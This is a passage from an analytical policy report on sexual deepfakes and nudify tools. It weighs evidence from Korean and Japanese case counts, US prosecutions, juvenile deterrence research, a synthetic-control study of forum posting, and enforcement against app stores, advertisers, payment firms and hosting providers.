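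Other Korean counts have risen. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos had come before the media regulator by August, already above the total for all of 2025. One picture can appear on many sites, and the regulator's count includes adults, so the increase does not rule out a fall in new victims. Jung's *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (2026) reports 3,052 victims aged 19 or under in 2025, the most since the national support centre began counting in 2018, but that total covers every kind of digital sex crime.

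The age of suspects may be a better guide to offending by classmates. Teenagers made up 81 percent of suspects by October 2024, 69 percent over the whole first crackdown, 62 percent in the year to October 2025 and 59 percent in the latest period. Schoolboys may have stopped sooner than adults, or police may have reached more adults because they can now charge people who buy and view the images. Counting teenage suspects by the date of the offence, rather than the date of arrest, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

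### Japan's rising count

Japan's police handled 123 cases of AI-generated sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 in the first half of 2025 and 114 in all of 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). In 83 of the 123 cases the suspect was a classmate or attended the victim's school, and 79 victims were at junior high school. These figures reflect the school problem much more closely than the Korean ones, which include adults and celebrities.

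Japan is an imperfect comparison group for Korea, although offences doubled there while they fell by a quarter in Korea, which had a crackdown. The doubling is unlikely to be due to chance, since random variation in counts of this size would rarely produce a gap of more than about 27. But victims and schools in Japan may only be starting to go to the police, as they were in Korea in the summer of 2024. The Japanese increase does weaken one explanation of the Korean fall, that young people everywhere were losing interest in the technology. It cannot show whether deterrence or fading attention in Korea explains the fall, because both are specific to Korea.

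### Prosecutions in the United States

American prosecutors have brought cases but have not produced a comparable series of figures. In 2026, the US Attorney's Office for southern Ohio announced what it believed to be the first conviction under the Take It Down Act. A Columbus man pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries, which the Act made an offence. Prosecutors could have brought the first two charges without the Act, so the conviction shows that they can use the new offence but not how much it adds.

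The older law on images of minors already covered the adults in the North Carolina and Texas cases. Federal prosecutors can rarely use the Take It Down Act against a 14-year-old, because the federal juvenile delinquency statute generally directs them to leave cases against minors to the states. State prosecutors and juvenile courts therefore handle cases against classmates, as in Louisiana. In December 2024 the district attorney of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two boys over images of about 60 girls. Juvenile courts usually keep their files closed, so outsiders seldom learn what sentence a boy received, whether he did it again or whether the girls thought the prosecution helped.

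A list of prosecutions doesn't show how many incidents occurred, so ten cases could be 10% of incidents or 0.01%. Comparing states with and without a law would also mislead unless researchers measured what share of victims went to the police.

### Certainty, severity and what teenagers expect

Nagin (2013) reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more than the severity of the sentence, and that lengthening sentences that are already long adds little. This differs from the usual theory of deterrence, in which an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the probability of punishment times its severity, so doubling either has the same effect.

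South Korea did both at once, but its courts had not been severe. 백 and 박 summarise three analyses of judgments in which 39 to 49 percent of defendants received suspended sentences. They also report that before 2024 offenders believed they would not be caught, and would be punished lightly if they were. Kim gives some support for the first belief. In 2023 police suspended 38 percent of their investigations into false sexual images, mostly because they could not find the suspect, compared with 11 percent for digital sex crimes generally.

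Police have since solved a larger share of the cases that reach them. Of the 1,827 deepfake offences in the year to October 2025, they solved 1,462, or 80 percent. But a maker's risk of being caught also depends on whether anyone reports him. If one in eight incidents reaches the police, an 80 percent solve rate gives him a 10 percent chance of being caught. If one in four did, his chance would double to 20 percent without any change in the law. Police also need data from foreign platforms, and The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* reports that these platforms answered only 58 percent of nearly 27,000 police requests.

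According to Kim, Korean police must generally tell a minor's parents about the investigation, and some victims give up on reporting when they learn this. Any rule that discourages victims from reporting makes punishment less certain, even if sentences also become longer.

Deterrence also requires a would-be offender to think of the act as a crime. A Seoul cybercrime officer told a 2026 forum that many young suspects had treated the pictures as entertainment among friends and said they had not realised it was a serious offence, though suspects have an obvious reason to say that. 백 and 박 cite an education ministry survey in which students knew well that it was wrong, criminal and hurtful to the victim. Most of Thorn's American respondents also thought it was illegal. Both accounts could be true if boys know the rule but do not connect it with what they are doing on a phone among friends. A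 visible case at a nearby school might deter them by making being caught seem more likely.

### Whether to prosecute minors

Korean law exempts children under 14 from criminal punishment. 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reports that when eight boys at one middle school made fakes of ten girls, police sent the four aged 14 or over to prosecutors and the four younger ones to juvenile court. Of the 506 suspects arrested in 2024 up to late October, 78 (about 15%) were under 14, so a policy that relied on criminal sentences would have missed them.

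The strongest argument for involving the police is their power to investigate, more than the sentence that may follow. Officers can seize a phone, establish who received the picture and identify victims who do not yet know. A school cannot do most of that. Some teenage offenders also do not act on impulse. Gyeonggi police arrested two people, one of them a teenage boy, for running a channel that sold deepfake exploitation material over eight months, and booked 24 of their customers. Letting such a boy off with a talk from the head teacher would signal to his victims that their case did not matter. And if no minor ever faced a court, classmates who make these images would run no risk of criminal punishment.

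A good deal of evidence on how courts affect young offenders weighs against prosecution. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) pooled 29 controlled studies of more than 7,000 young people. Those who went through the juvenile courts did no better than those whom officials diverted or released, and on average offended slightly more. *Crossroads in Juvenile Justice* (Cauffman and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,216 boys for five years after a first arrest for a moderately serious offence. Those formally processed were more likely to be arrested again and less likely to finish school than similar boys whose cases officials handled informally.

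Sexual reoffending by minors is also rare. Caldwell (2016), in *Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates*, found that about 5 percent of juveniles who had been through the courts for sexual offences were caught for another within roughly five years, and under 3 percent in more recent studies. At 5 percent, a court that halved the risk would prevent one further detected offence for every 40 boys it dealt with. Like the Korean figures, these rates count only reported offences.

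None of this research followed boys who made fake nudes, and they may differ from the young people caught shoplifting or fighting in the diversion studies. The research also mostly measures whether the young person in court reoffends, while the usual argument for prosecution is that it deters others. There is little evidence on whether it deters other juveniles. *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Requirements Deter Juvenile Sex Crimes?* (Letourneau and colleagues, 2010) examined South Carolina's decision to put minors on its register and found no deterrent effect on first offences. Registration is a severe penalty that does little to make detection more likely, so the result roughly fits Nagin's conclusion.

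The better-supported policy is therefore to investigate every report but prosecute few minors. Police would take the phone, trace the recipients and have the copies deleted. Most first offenders under 18 would then go to a diversion programme, with court reserved for those who sell images, blackmail victims or continue after being caught. This keeps the part of deterrence that works, a high chance of being found out, and avoids the court process that seems to make reoffending more likely. The policy would fail if victims felt that diversion meant their reports were not taken seriously and stopped reporting, because offenders would then be less likely to be caught.

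## Online activity before and after the Take It Down Act and a major site closure

Researchers can count forum posts that nobody has reported, so posting records avoid the main weakness of police figures. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that posting of fakes rose on three sites after the House vote on the Take It Down Act and the closure of a large deepfake site. This counts against any claim that either event shrank the trade. It is much weaker evidence that either event caused the rise, and it is almost no evidence of the Act's effects in operation.

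The closed site, MrDeepfakes, opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes community, so it was a product of displacement from Reddit. The House passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and the site shut on 5 May. A notice on the site gave the loss of a service provider as the reason, and nobody has confirmed a link with the vote.

### How a synthetic control works

Posting also rises and falls with outages, holidays and a site's growth. The synthetic control method estimates what posting would have been without the event, using other series that had the same fluctuations but that the event should not have affected.

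The researchers start with the treated subforum, the section they expect the event to affect. On the first forum, which the study calls Website A, this is the section for fakes. The site's other sections, each for a different kind of adult content, form the comparison pool.

A computer then gives each comparison section a weight. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. The computer chooses the weights so that the weighted average follows the treated section as closely as possible in the weeks *before* the event:

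estimate for week t = w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …

Suppose the fakes section had 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before the event, while Section X had 60, 70 and 80, and Section Y had 140, 150 and 160. The average of X and Y matches the fakes section exactly in all three weeks. If X then has 90 posts in the week after the event and Y has 170, the fakes section would be expected to have 130 without the event. If it had 180, the estimated effect is the gap of 50 posts.

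A gap could also arise by chance, so the researchers run placebo tests, repeating the analysis on every comparison section as if the event had happened there. For each section, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it, so that a section with a poor fit before the event does not appear to show a large effect. They then rank the ratios. If the fakes section has the largest ratio among 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

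No section can rank higher than first, so 1/27 is also the lowest p-value possible with 27 sections. With ten sections, the lowest is 0.10, no matter how large the gap is.

### What happened on the three sites

The data run from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025 and include 23 weeks after the House vote. A "new contributor" is someone who posted after at least two months without posting.

| Site and section | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank | p-value | Lowest possible |
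|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes: new contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated: new contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 4chan, adult request board: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
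| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 | 0.021 |

The gain of 737 posts on Website A is large, since its fakes section received about 75,000 posts over the year, or about 1,450 a week. The gain on Website B is modest compared with the average of about 850 posts a week in its AI category.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05 or is the lowest possible. The 4chan result, the largest in the table, meets only the second criterion. The request board differed from its estimate more than the nine other boards did, but one of the ten had to rank first, so this result has the weakest statistical support in the table.

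Taken together, the rankings are still hard to attribute to luck. The treated sections ranked first in five of the seven tests, when about 0.25 first places would be expected if they were no different from the rest. The tests overlap, since posts and contributors on one site tend to rise and fall together, but something unusual did happen in these sections, though the placebo ranking cannot identify the cause.

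The null results make this harder to interpret. On Website B, activity in the "Fakes" category did not change, while activity in the "AI-generated" category did. The site gives users no guidance on which label to choose, so some may have switched labels. Some pictures in the AI category may also show invented people, whom the Act does not protect.

### Did the vote or the closure cause the rise?

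Website A began to diverge from its estimate in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, before the vote and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro noticed this and re-ran the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March, the deadline for platforms to comply with duties under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week. But the ratio of the squared gaps after the assumed date to those before it rose from 79 to 635. Because the later gap was about the same, nearly all of the increase must come from a closer match before that date. The data therefore fit a break in March much better than one in late April.

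One suggested explanation is that users anticipated the American law or responded to the British one. Either is possible, but it is less clear why a coming law against publishing fakes would lead people to publish more of them. They may have been moving from another site, but the major site that later closed was still open in March.

The study gives too little weight to the possibility that AI images were spreading that spring because the tools were getting better and cheaper. The comparison sections hold mostly ordinary photographs, videos and drawings, so this would have made activity in the AI sections grow faster than in the others even without the vote or the closure. A synthetic control accounts for a general rise in traffic to a site, but not for a rise specific to the treated section. Comparing sections for AI fakes of real people with sections for AI images of invented people would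 come closer to isolating the law's effect.

The events may also have affected the comparison sections. The Take It Down Act covers authentic intimate images as well as fakes, and the British rules apply to pornography in general. If these measures reduced posting elsewhere on the sites, they lowered the estimate and made the gap look larger than it was.

Other events in those weeks also make the before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. 4chan went offline on 14 April and came back on 25 April, three days before the vote, and its request board took until about 19 May to return to its earlier trend. Also in May, a large public library of image models removed those made to imitate real people. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) counted a brief spike in July and August in 4chan users' mentions of the tools and files for making fakes, and they suggest that some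 of this activity had moved there from the library. However, their data begin in June, so they cannot compare the spike with the months before the removal.

MrDeepfakes also seems too small for its closure to explain the increase on Website A. It averaged about 134 posts a week over its seven years, and the increase on Website A alone was 5.5 times that. If every regular poster had moved to Website A and kept posting at the same rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average at the end, but to account for the whole increase it would have had to be more than five times busier, with all its posters moving to Website A. Post counts are also an imperfect comparison, since a post on MrDeepfakes might be a finished video and a post on 4chan might be a single line asking for a picture.

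The study did not follow individual users from the closed site to the others, so its conclusion that regulatory pressure "primarily displaced activity" is stronger than its evidence. Its finding of net growth in posting has better support.

### What the study could not test

The Act's criminal offence took effect on 19 May 2025, three weeks into the 23-week study period. The data ended before the first conviction, in 2026, and almost eight months before the 48-hour removal duty began. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore measured the effect of an announcement, which should be small if the certainty of being caught is what deters people.

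Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a long-running 4chan thread on fakes, along with 78,308 Reddit posts and comments. In October, one 4chan user asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests. Another said no, and pointed out that people were still posting fakes of celebrities every day. Other users moved to encrypted group chats because they believed the law did not reach them. Forum counts miss these moves, so a future fall in public posts might partly reflect people switching to private chats.

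No published study appears to cover the period after 19 May 2026. The three sites are likely to respond differently to a federally enforced removal duty. Website A does not honour any removal requests. 4chan accepts them, but its posts disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. Website B generally complies. Enforcement could therefore change a good deal on Website B but very little on Website A, which had the clearest growth.

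### Adult forums and classmates

Website A bars pictures of minors, so activity there is weak evidence about school cases. In the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 0.45 percent of comments targeted private individuals and 1.5 percent referred to minors, though many of the comments referring to minors were about adult celebrities.

4chan's request board overlaps more with the school problem. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86 percent asked for a fake of a real person. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and users often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, though the classmates may well be university students.

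Not every request produces an image, however. In the thread that Medeiros and colleagues analysed, they found replies supplying an image for only 62 of 17,702 requests, or 0.4 percent. The true share is higher because their software tends to miss replies, and some threads on the request board contain dozens of images. Even so, 3,294 extra posts a week could mean far fewer than 3,294 extra victims.

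A boy who makes a fake of a girl in his class does not need a forum, so school cases could double or halve without any change on the three sites. Forum activity is evidence of whether a measure discourages committed adult users, and so far there is no sign that a vote in Congress did. Boys who act on a dare might be easier or harder to deter, and it is not possible to tell which from forum counts.

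### The precedent of FOSTA and Backpage

A similar law and site closure had come close together seven years earlier. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution and removed some of the legal immunity of sites that carried advertisements for trafficked people. Congress passed it on 21 March 2018. Two days later Craigslist, the classifieds site, took down its personals section. The Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, on 6 April, and the law took effect on 11 April.

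Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, asked whether the two closures changed anything offline. Every American city lost the same two sites at nearly the same time, so no city could serve as an untouched control. They compared cities by how much they had used the sites instead. In 153 cities of at least 100,000 people, the two sites had carried on average about 5,400 sex advertisements a month per 100,000 residents, but the figure ranged from 431 to more than 37,000. The model is roughly

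outcome = city's usual level + month's usual level + β × (earlier advertisements per 100,000) × (1 after the closures, 0 before)

Zeng and colleagues found that the closures had no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded sex-trafficking cases, killings of women or reported rapes. If the closures reduced violence against women, it should have fallen more in cities that had relied heavily on the sites.

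They also found out why, using daily counts from 14 advertising sites. The number of advertisements dropped at once, then returned to near its old level within six months, spread over more sites. Sites outside American jurisdiction accounted for about 75 percent of the growth on the remaining sites. This is better evidence of displacement than there is in the deepfake study, because the volume gained roughly matches the volume lost.

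The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that operators moved their platforms overseas and that investigators then had more trouble gathering tips and evidence. By March 2021 federal prosecutors had brought one case under FOSTA's new offence. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was new and that older statutes already worked well for them. The first Take It Down conviction likewise rested partly on older offences.

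FOSTA and the Backpage seizure came five days apart, which makes it impossible to attribute changes in the market to one or the other, as OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* notes. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022), a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, treats the results of Zeng and colleagues as showing the effect of the statute, though strictly they show the effect of closing two sites. The effects of the House vote on the Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes are similarly hard to separate, although MrDeepfakes was closed by its operators rather than by police.

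The analogy is limited because people who sell sex online earn a living by it, which gives them a strong reason to find a new site within days. A boy who has lost his app has no income at stake and may give up if the next one takes effort to find. Most forum traders fall between the two, since many share fakes for free. Zeng and colleagues also point out that in research on online piracy, blocking one or two large sites mostly moved users elsewhere, but when authorities disrupted enough sites, some users turned to legal sources. The effect of closing one site is therefore weak evidence about the effect of closing many.

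### State laws, and a better test

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether state laws against sharing intimate images without consent, often called "revenge porn" laws, reduced the number of people whose images were shared. Only three states had such an offence when campaigners wrote the first model law, and 41 had one by 2019. South Carolina became the last state to adopt one in May 2025, according to the law firm C.A. Goldberg. The fifty states adopted similar laws at different dates over more than a decade, which should have produced unusually good evidence because researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

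Researchers have studied other questions. Cole and Cole (2022), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Legislation Combating Digital Non-consensual Sexually Explicit Image Distribution*, analysed court cases, which can show how prosecutors use the statutes but not how many people break them. *Revenge Porn*, a review of the state statutes, calls the empirical literature on the harms and the law insufficient. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, surveyed more than 1,200 American internet users about a hypothetical law against online harassment and concluded that it would encourage victims to speak and take part online. If so, a good law would also raise the number of cases police record.

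Researchers have evaluated laws that states adopted at different times in two related fields. In one of these, age verification, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) studied laws in 18 states that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. For their paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, they built a synthetic control from states without such a law and registered their preferred analysis in advance so that they could not choose a convenient one later. They also tried other reasonable analyses, producing 3,200 estimates in all. Three months after the laws passed, Google searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 percent. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48 percent, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, by 24 percent.

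These percentages do not cancel out, because they apply to different starting numbers of searches. If the complying site had 200 searches and the other 100, the changes would leave 98 and 148, a net fall of 54. Lang and colleagues think there was probably a net reduction. In passages quoted by Reason magazine, they also warn that searches are not visits and that Google's data cannot separate teenagers from adults, which seriously limits the data's use in evaluating laws meant to protect children.

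*Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors Among Teenagers* compared teenagers in states with and without anti-bullying laws, before and after the laws passed. The laws reduced bullying, depression and suicidal thoughts, with the largest effects among girls and among gay, lesbian, bisexual and questioning teenagers. The suicide rate of girls aged 14 to 18 fell by 13 to 16 percent. These findings concern victims and show that state laws on how pupils treat each other can have measurable effects. But anti-bullying laws mostly work through schools, so the result does not carry over to criminal penalties.

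A similar study of deepfake laws would start by sorting them, because the total counts combine different kinds of law. 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* counts Michigan as the 48th state with one, but that total includes laws on political fakes. *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), by the legislative-tracking firm MultiState, finds that over half the states make sexual deepfakes a crime, but penalties and the treatment of minors differ widely. States also passed their laws at different times. California, Texas and Virginia passed the first in 2019, according to Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (2025), and bills surged in 2024. According to MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* (2023), Louisiana and Texas passed laws specifically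 on sexual deepfakes of minors in 2023, while the laws of California and Illinois at that time let victims sue but carried no criminal penalty.

Researchers could then compare each state, before and after its law took effect, with states that had not yet passed one. They should not compare later adopters with earlier ones, because if the early laws are still gradually reducing abuse, the later laws will look less effective than they are. The comparison still works under the federal Act, which reached every state on the same day and, as WashU Law's *Explicit Images* explains, leaves state laws in force. After May 2025, though, it can measure only what a state law adds to the federal one.

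This design suits school cases better than forums, because a forum user's state is usually unknown, while a boy, the girl he targets and the police who might visit him are nearly always in the same state.

Researchers lack state-level data on how many teenagers have had fake nudes made of them. Thorn's 2025 survey of 657 teenagers included only about 13 per state, too few to compare states. The federal government's survey of high-school students, run every two years, and the states' own versions reach enough students to do this if they included a question on whether anyone had made a fake nude of the respondent and in what year. Knowing the year would let researchers reconstruct the period before the laws from a single survey, though the answers would rely on memory. The question would have to be added soon, because more than half the states already have a law, and the 2019 laws came before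 there were enough cases in schools to detect a change.

Minnesota's ban on nudify tools, which carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, starts on 1 August 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Researchers could study its effect by building a synthetic Minnesota from other states and tracking searches for the tools and for VPNs, as Lang and colleagues did. Texas and California would have to be excluded because they have passed their own laws against operators. With the 47 remaining states, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/48, or about 0.02, which is low enough for a result from one state to be informative. Researchers would still need to survey Minnesota pupils, and repeat the survey in a neighbouring state, to establish whether fewer girls were targeted.

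## Action against suppliers: app stores, advertisers, payment firms and tool websites

Minnesota's ban punishes the people who run nudify tools and leaves their users to other laws. Going after suppliers is attractive because there are millions of teenagers but only hundreds of tools, which depend on a few dozen ordinary companies for customers, payments and web hosting. Since 2025 those companies have removed hundreds of thousands of advertisements and well over a hundred apps, but traffic to the largest sites has held steady. The best evidence that use fell comes from Australia, where a regulator pursued services one at a time. Nobody has yet measured whether fewer children became victims.

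### How the tools reach and charge people

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the fullest map of the trade, identified 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Between December 2025 and March 2026 these sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them on the busiest site. Graphika's 2023 count of 24 million covered far fewer services, so the two totals do not show how fast the trade grew.

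A typical site gives a new user one to five free pictures, then sells credits or a subscription. Some charge as little as $1 a picture. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 sites and estimated that the trade might be worth up to $36 million a year. The larger sites pay other people to bring in customers, and one claims to have paid out $2.6 million in commissions. There are also fewer businesses than sites. The institute looked more closely at 28 of the sites and traced at least 12 groups of domains that each seemed to share an operator.

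| Third party | What it supplies | How far the trade depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apps, and payment inside them | 64 different apps in January 2026 |
| Search engines | Visitors | 25% of visits to the ten busiest sites |
| Social media | Visitors | 3.6% of visits to the same ten |
| Display advertising | Visitors | 2.7% of visits to the same ten |
| Payment firms | Card payments | Names of the three most common on 20 to 39 of 181 sites each |
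| Hosting and delivery firms | Keeping the site online | Two firms serve 132 of 181 sites |
| Log-in services | Quick sign-up | Google's sign-in on 53 of 85 sites in 2025 |
| Domain registrars | The web address | One registrar serves 65 of 181 sites |

The institute found no sign that the payment and hosting firms knew what these customers were selling.

More than half of the visits to the ten busiest sites were direct, mostly from people who typed or had saved the address. No search engine or advertiser can cut those off. But the shares count visits, so someone who goes every day for three months counts 90 times as much as someone who goes once. Thorn's small group of young makers mostly found the technology through social media or search engines, which suggests that beginners rely on mainstream services far more than the traffic figures imply.

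### What the app stores removed

The Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) announced the Tech Transparency Project's January count of "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* notes that 38 apps were in both stores, so adding the two totals would count those apps twice. The Tech Transparency Project counted again in April for its *Dangerous by Design* and in October for its *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access* (2026).

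| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps found | 55 Google, 47 Apple | 20 Google, 18 Apple | 135 in all |
| Downloads of those apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Lifetime revenue of those apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removals afterwards | More than two dozen by each company | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google | Some, but they still worked on phones that had them |

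These numbers are not evidence of a fall and then a surge, because the April and October tests used different searches. In April the testers tried the top ten results for seven search terms. In October they tried the top 15 for 14 terms, several of them general ones that also bring up ordinary photo and video editors. The October totals for downloads and revenue cover all uses of those apps, and most of their users have probably never used them to undress anyone in an image. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner, wrongly describes the $3.9 billion as the revenue of Apple and Google. It is what customers worldwide spent in the apps, and the stores keep only a commission.

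The removals do not show that the supply of apps shrank. The January and April counts led to at least 72 removals, and by June Apple and Google had removed another 43 apps that Indicator had flagged. In July San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026). Apple removed three of them, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). That makes about 118 removals if none overlap, but the October search still found 135 apps.

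In one of the few like-for-like tests, the institute's researchers searched both stores in March 2026 with terms that sellers commonly use and found numerous nudify apps. In June the same terms found none, and by October both stores were also blocking the most explicit searches. This is a real gain, but general terms still led the watchdog's test accounts, registered to a 13-year-old boy, to dozens of working apps. Parental controls did not prevent this, because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

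Some developers also changed their products. Two apps that produced nudes when the watchdog tested them in January no longer did so in April, though both still put women into bikinis. Removal counts don't include such changes, which may matter as much as deletions because they affect people who already have the app.

Other operators have hidden what their apps do. WIRED found a network of more than 400 apps and domains that posed as everyday services such as language lessons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026). The apps showed some users an ordinary product and others a deepfake generator. Arriving from a Facebook or Instagram advertisement was apparently one trigger for the generator. Apple removed 19 of the apps. It had tightened its rules against hidden features in October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. It is too early to say whether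 the new rules work.

### Advertising, search and paid promoters

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 344,000 advertisements for nudify tools in three months. In June 2025 it also sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised a nudify app. A large removal total can result from good enforcement or from a large increase in new advertisements. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, written in late 2025, counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools that Meta had run since 10 September, and more than 25,000 over the year. These counts include only advertisements that got past Meta's checks and that outsiders found.

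Indicator's traffic figures cover the months before and after Meta filed its lawsuit. Ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in total in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. One leading site had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. If that site is one of the ten, traffic to the other nine fell by roughly 7 percent, so the trade may have become more concentrated without shrinking.

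This comparison could hardly have detected an effect of Meta's action, however. Display advertising and social media together account for about 6 percent of visits to the busiest sites, so ending both would at first cut traffic by only that much, and ordinary growth could hide the drop. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that the advertisements mostly promote smaller sites and apps. Removing them should therefore hurt newcomers most, so researchers would need to look at new and small services to detect an effect.

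Search engines send nudify sites four times as many visits as social media and advertising combined. When the institute searched from Britain, the three most used search engines all returned links to nudify tools on the first page, often through articles ranking the tools. Six AI chatbots all refused the same request. Ding and colleagues note that attorneys general have written to search engines and payment firms about the trade. But nobody seems to have published traffic figures from before and after a search engine removed these results, and that comparison is probably the most useful experiment missing from this field.

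Promoters of nudify apps respond quickly when their rewards change. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned a commercial nudify app, and two-thirds of them had posted a referral link, which earns the poster credits. In October 2025 the most-promoted app changed its terms so that it could cancel users' credits. Mentions of it collapsed, and most of the remaining ones were complaints. Some promoters moved to other apps, and 27 percent already advertised more than one. The operator made this change itself, and the study measured promotion rather than use, but the result suggests that ending referral rewards would reduce promotion on these forums faster than banning accounts one by one.

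### Payment firms and Civitai

A payment firm can in theory shut down a business by refusing to serve it, but many of the card logos on nudify sites are misleading. When the institute's researchers followed payments on 28 sites, they found that the card option went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank may never see what the customer bought. At least four of the sites also accept a messaging app's own currency, which people buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Both companies forbid nudify apps, but their payment systems handle some of the money spent on these sites.

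The institute reports that prices have dropped significantly as the tools have multiplied, which suggests that payment firms are not making the trade expensive to run. A more basic problem in school cases is that a boy who wants one picture of one girl can use a free trial. Cutting off payments would affect him only if the operator could no longer afford to offer free trials.

Payment pressure had its clearest effect on Civitai, a public library of image models, which in May 2025 removed models made to imitate real people. Before that, researchers had counted nearly 35,000 such models available to the public, most on Civitai and similar sites. Medeiros and colleagues later found 156 such models, targeting 141 famous women, in guides that circulated on 4chan. That is under half a percent of the earlier count, though private groups no doubt hold many more. In July, one 4chan user complained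 that people now had to make their own models and that those of two celebrities could not be found.

So the supply of such files could still have fallen a lot overall, even though 4chan users briefly discussed them more that summer. But the people who used these models were mostly making fakes of celebrities with image software on their own computers. A boy with a nudify app did not need Civitai, so the change probably did little for schools.

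### Letters, lawsuits and seized domains

In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites, alleging that they had no way for people to request removal of intimate images, as the Take It Down Act requires, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*. Those 12 are about 7 percent of the sites the institute found. A site could comply by adding a request form and keep selling fake nudes, because the Act regulates published images and does not ban the tools.

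In the same period, the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security seized two domains, the first seizures under the Act, according to NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against pornography and sexual exploitation, calls this a milestone. Both sites published AI fakes, so the seizures removed places to see the images but not the tools that make them. The Backpage seizure showed that volume can return within months, and there seem to be no traffic figures for other fake-image sites after the 2026 seizures.

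In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 heavily used nudify sites, and within a year the office said that ten were offline or closed to Californians. Traffic to the ten leading sites identified by Indicator still grew slightly over the following summer. Users of the closed sites may have moved to ones that stayed open, or the ten closed sites may have been small.

The city's 2026 letters to Apple and Google shift its target from site operators to app stores. They rely on a California law that covers anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making of such images. App stores are easier to find than operators and have a great deal to lose. Four-fifths of the 181 sites hide who registered the domain, and one of the busiest has companies in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law.

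Hosting firms are an obvious next target because two of them host nearly three-quarters of the sites. But modern hosting lets an operator rebuild quickly on another service, so the institute expects cut-offs to last only if several providers act together. No provider seems to have tried this on a measurable scale.

### Australia: where the visits went

In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, formally warned a British company that ran three nudify services, which together received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. By November, according to eSafety, the company had withdrawn all three from Australia.

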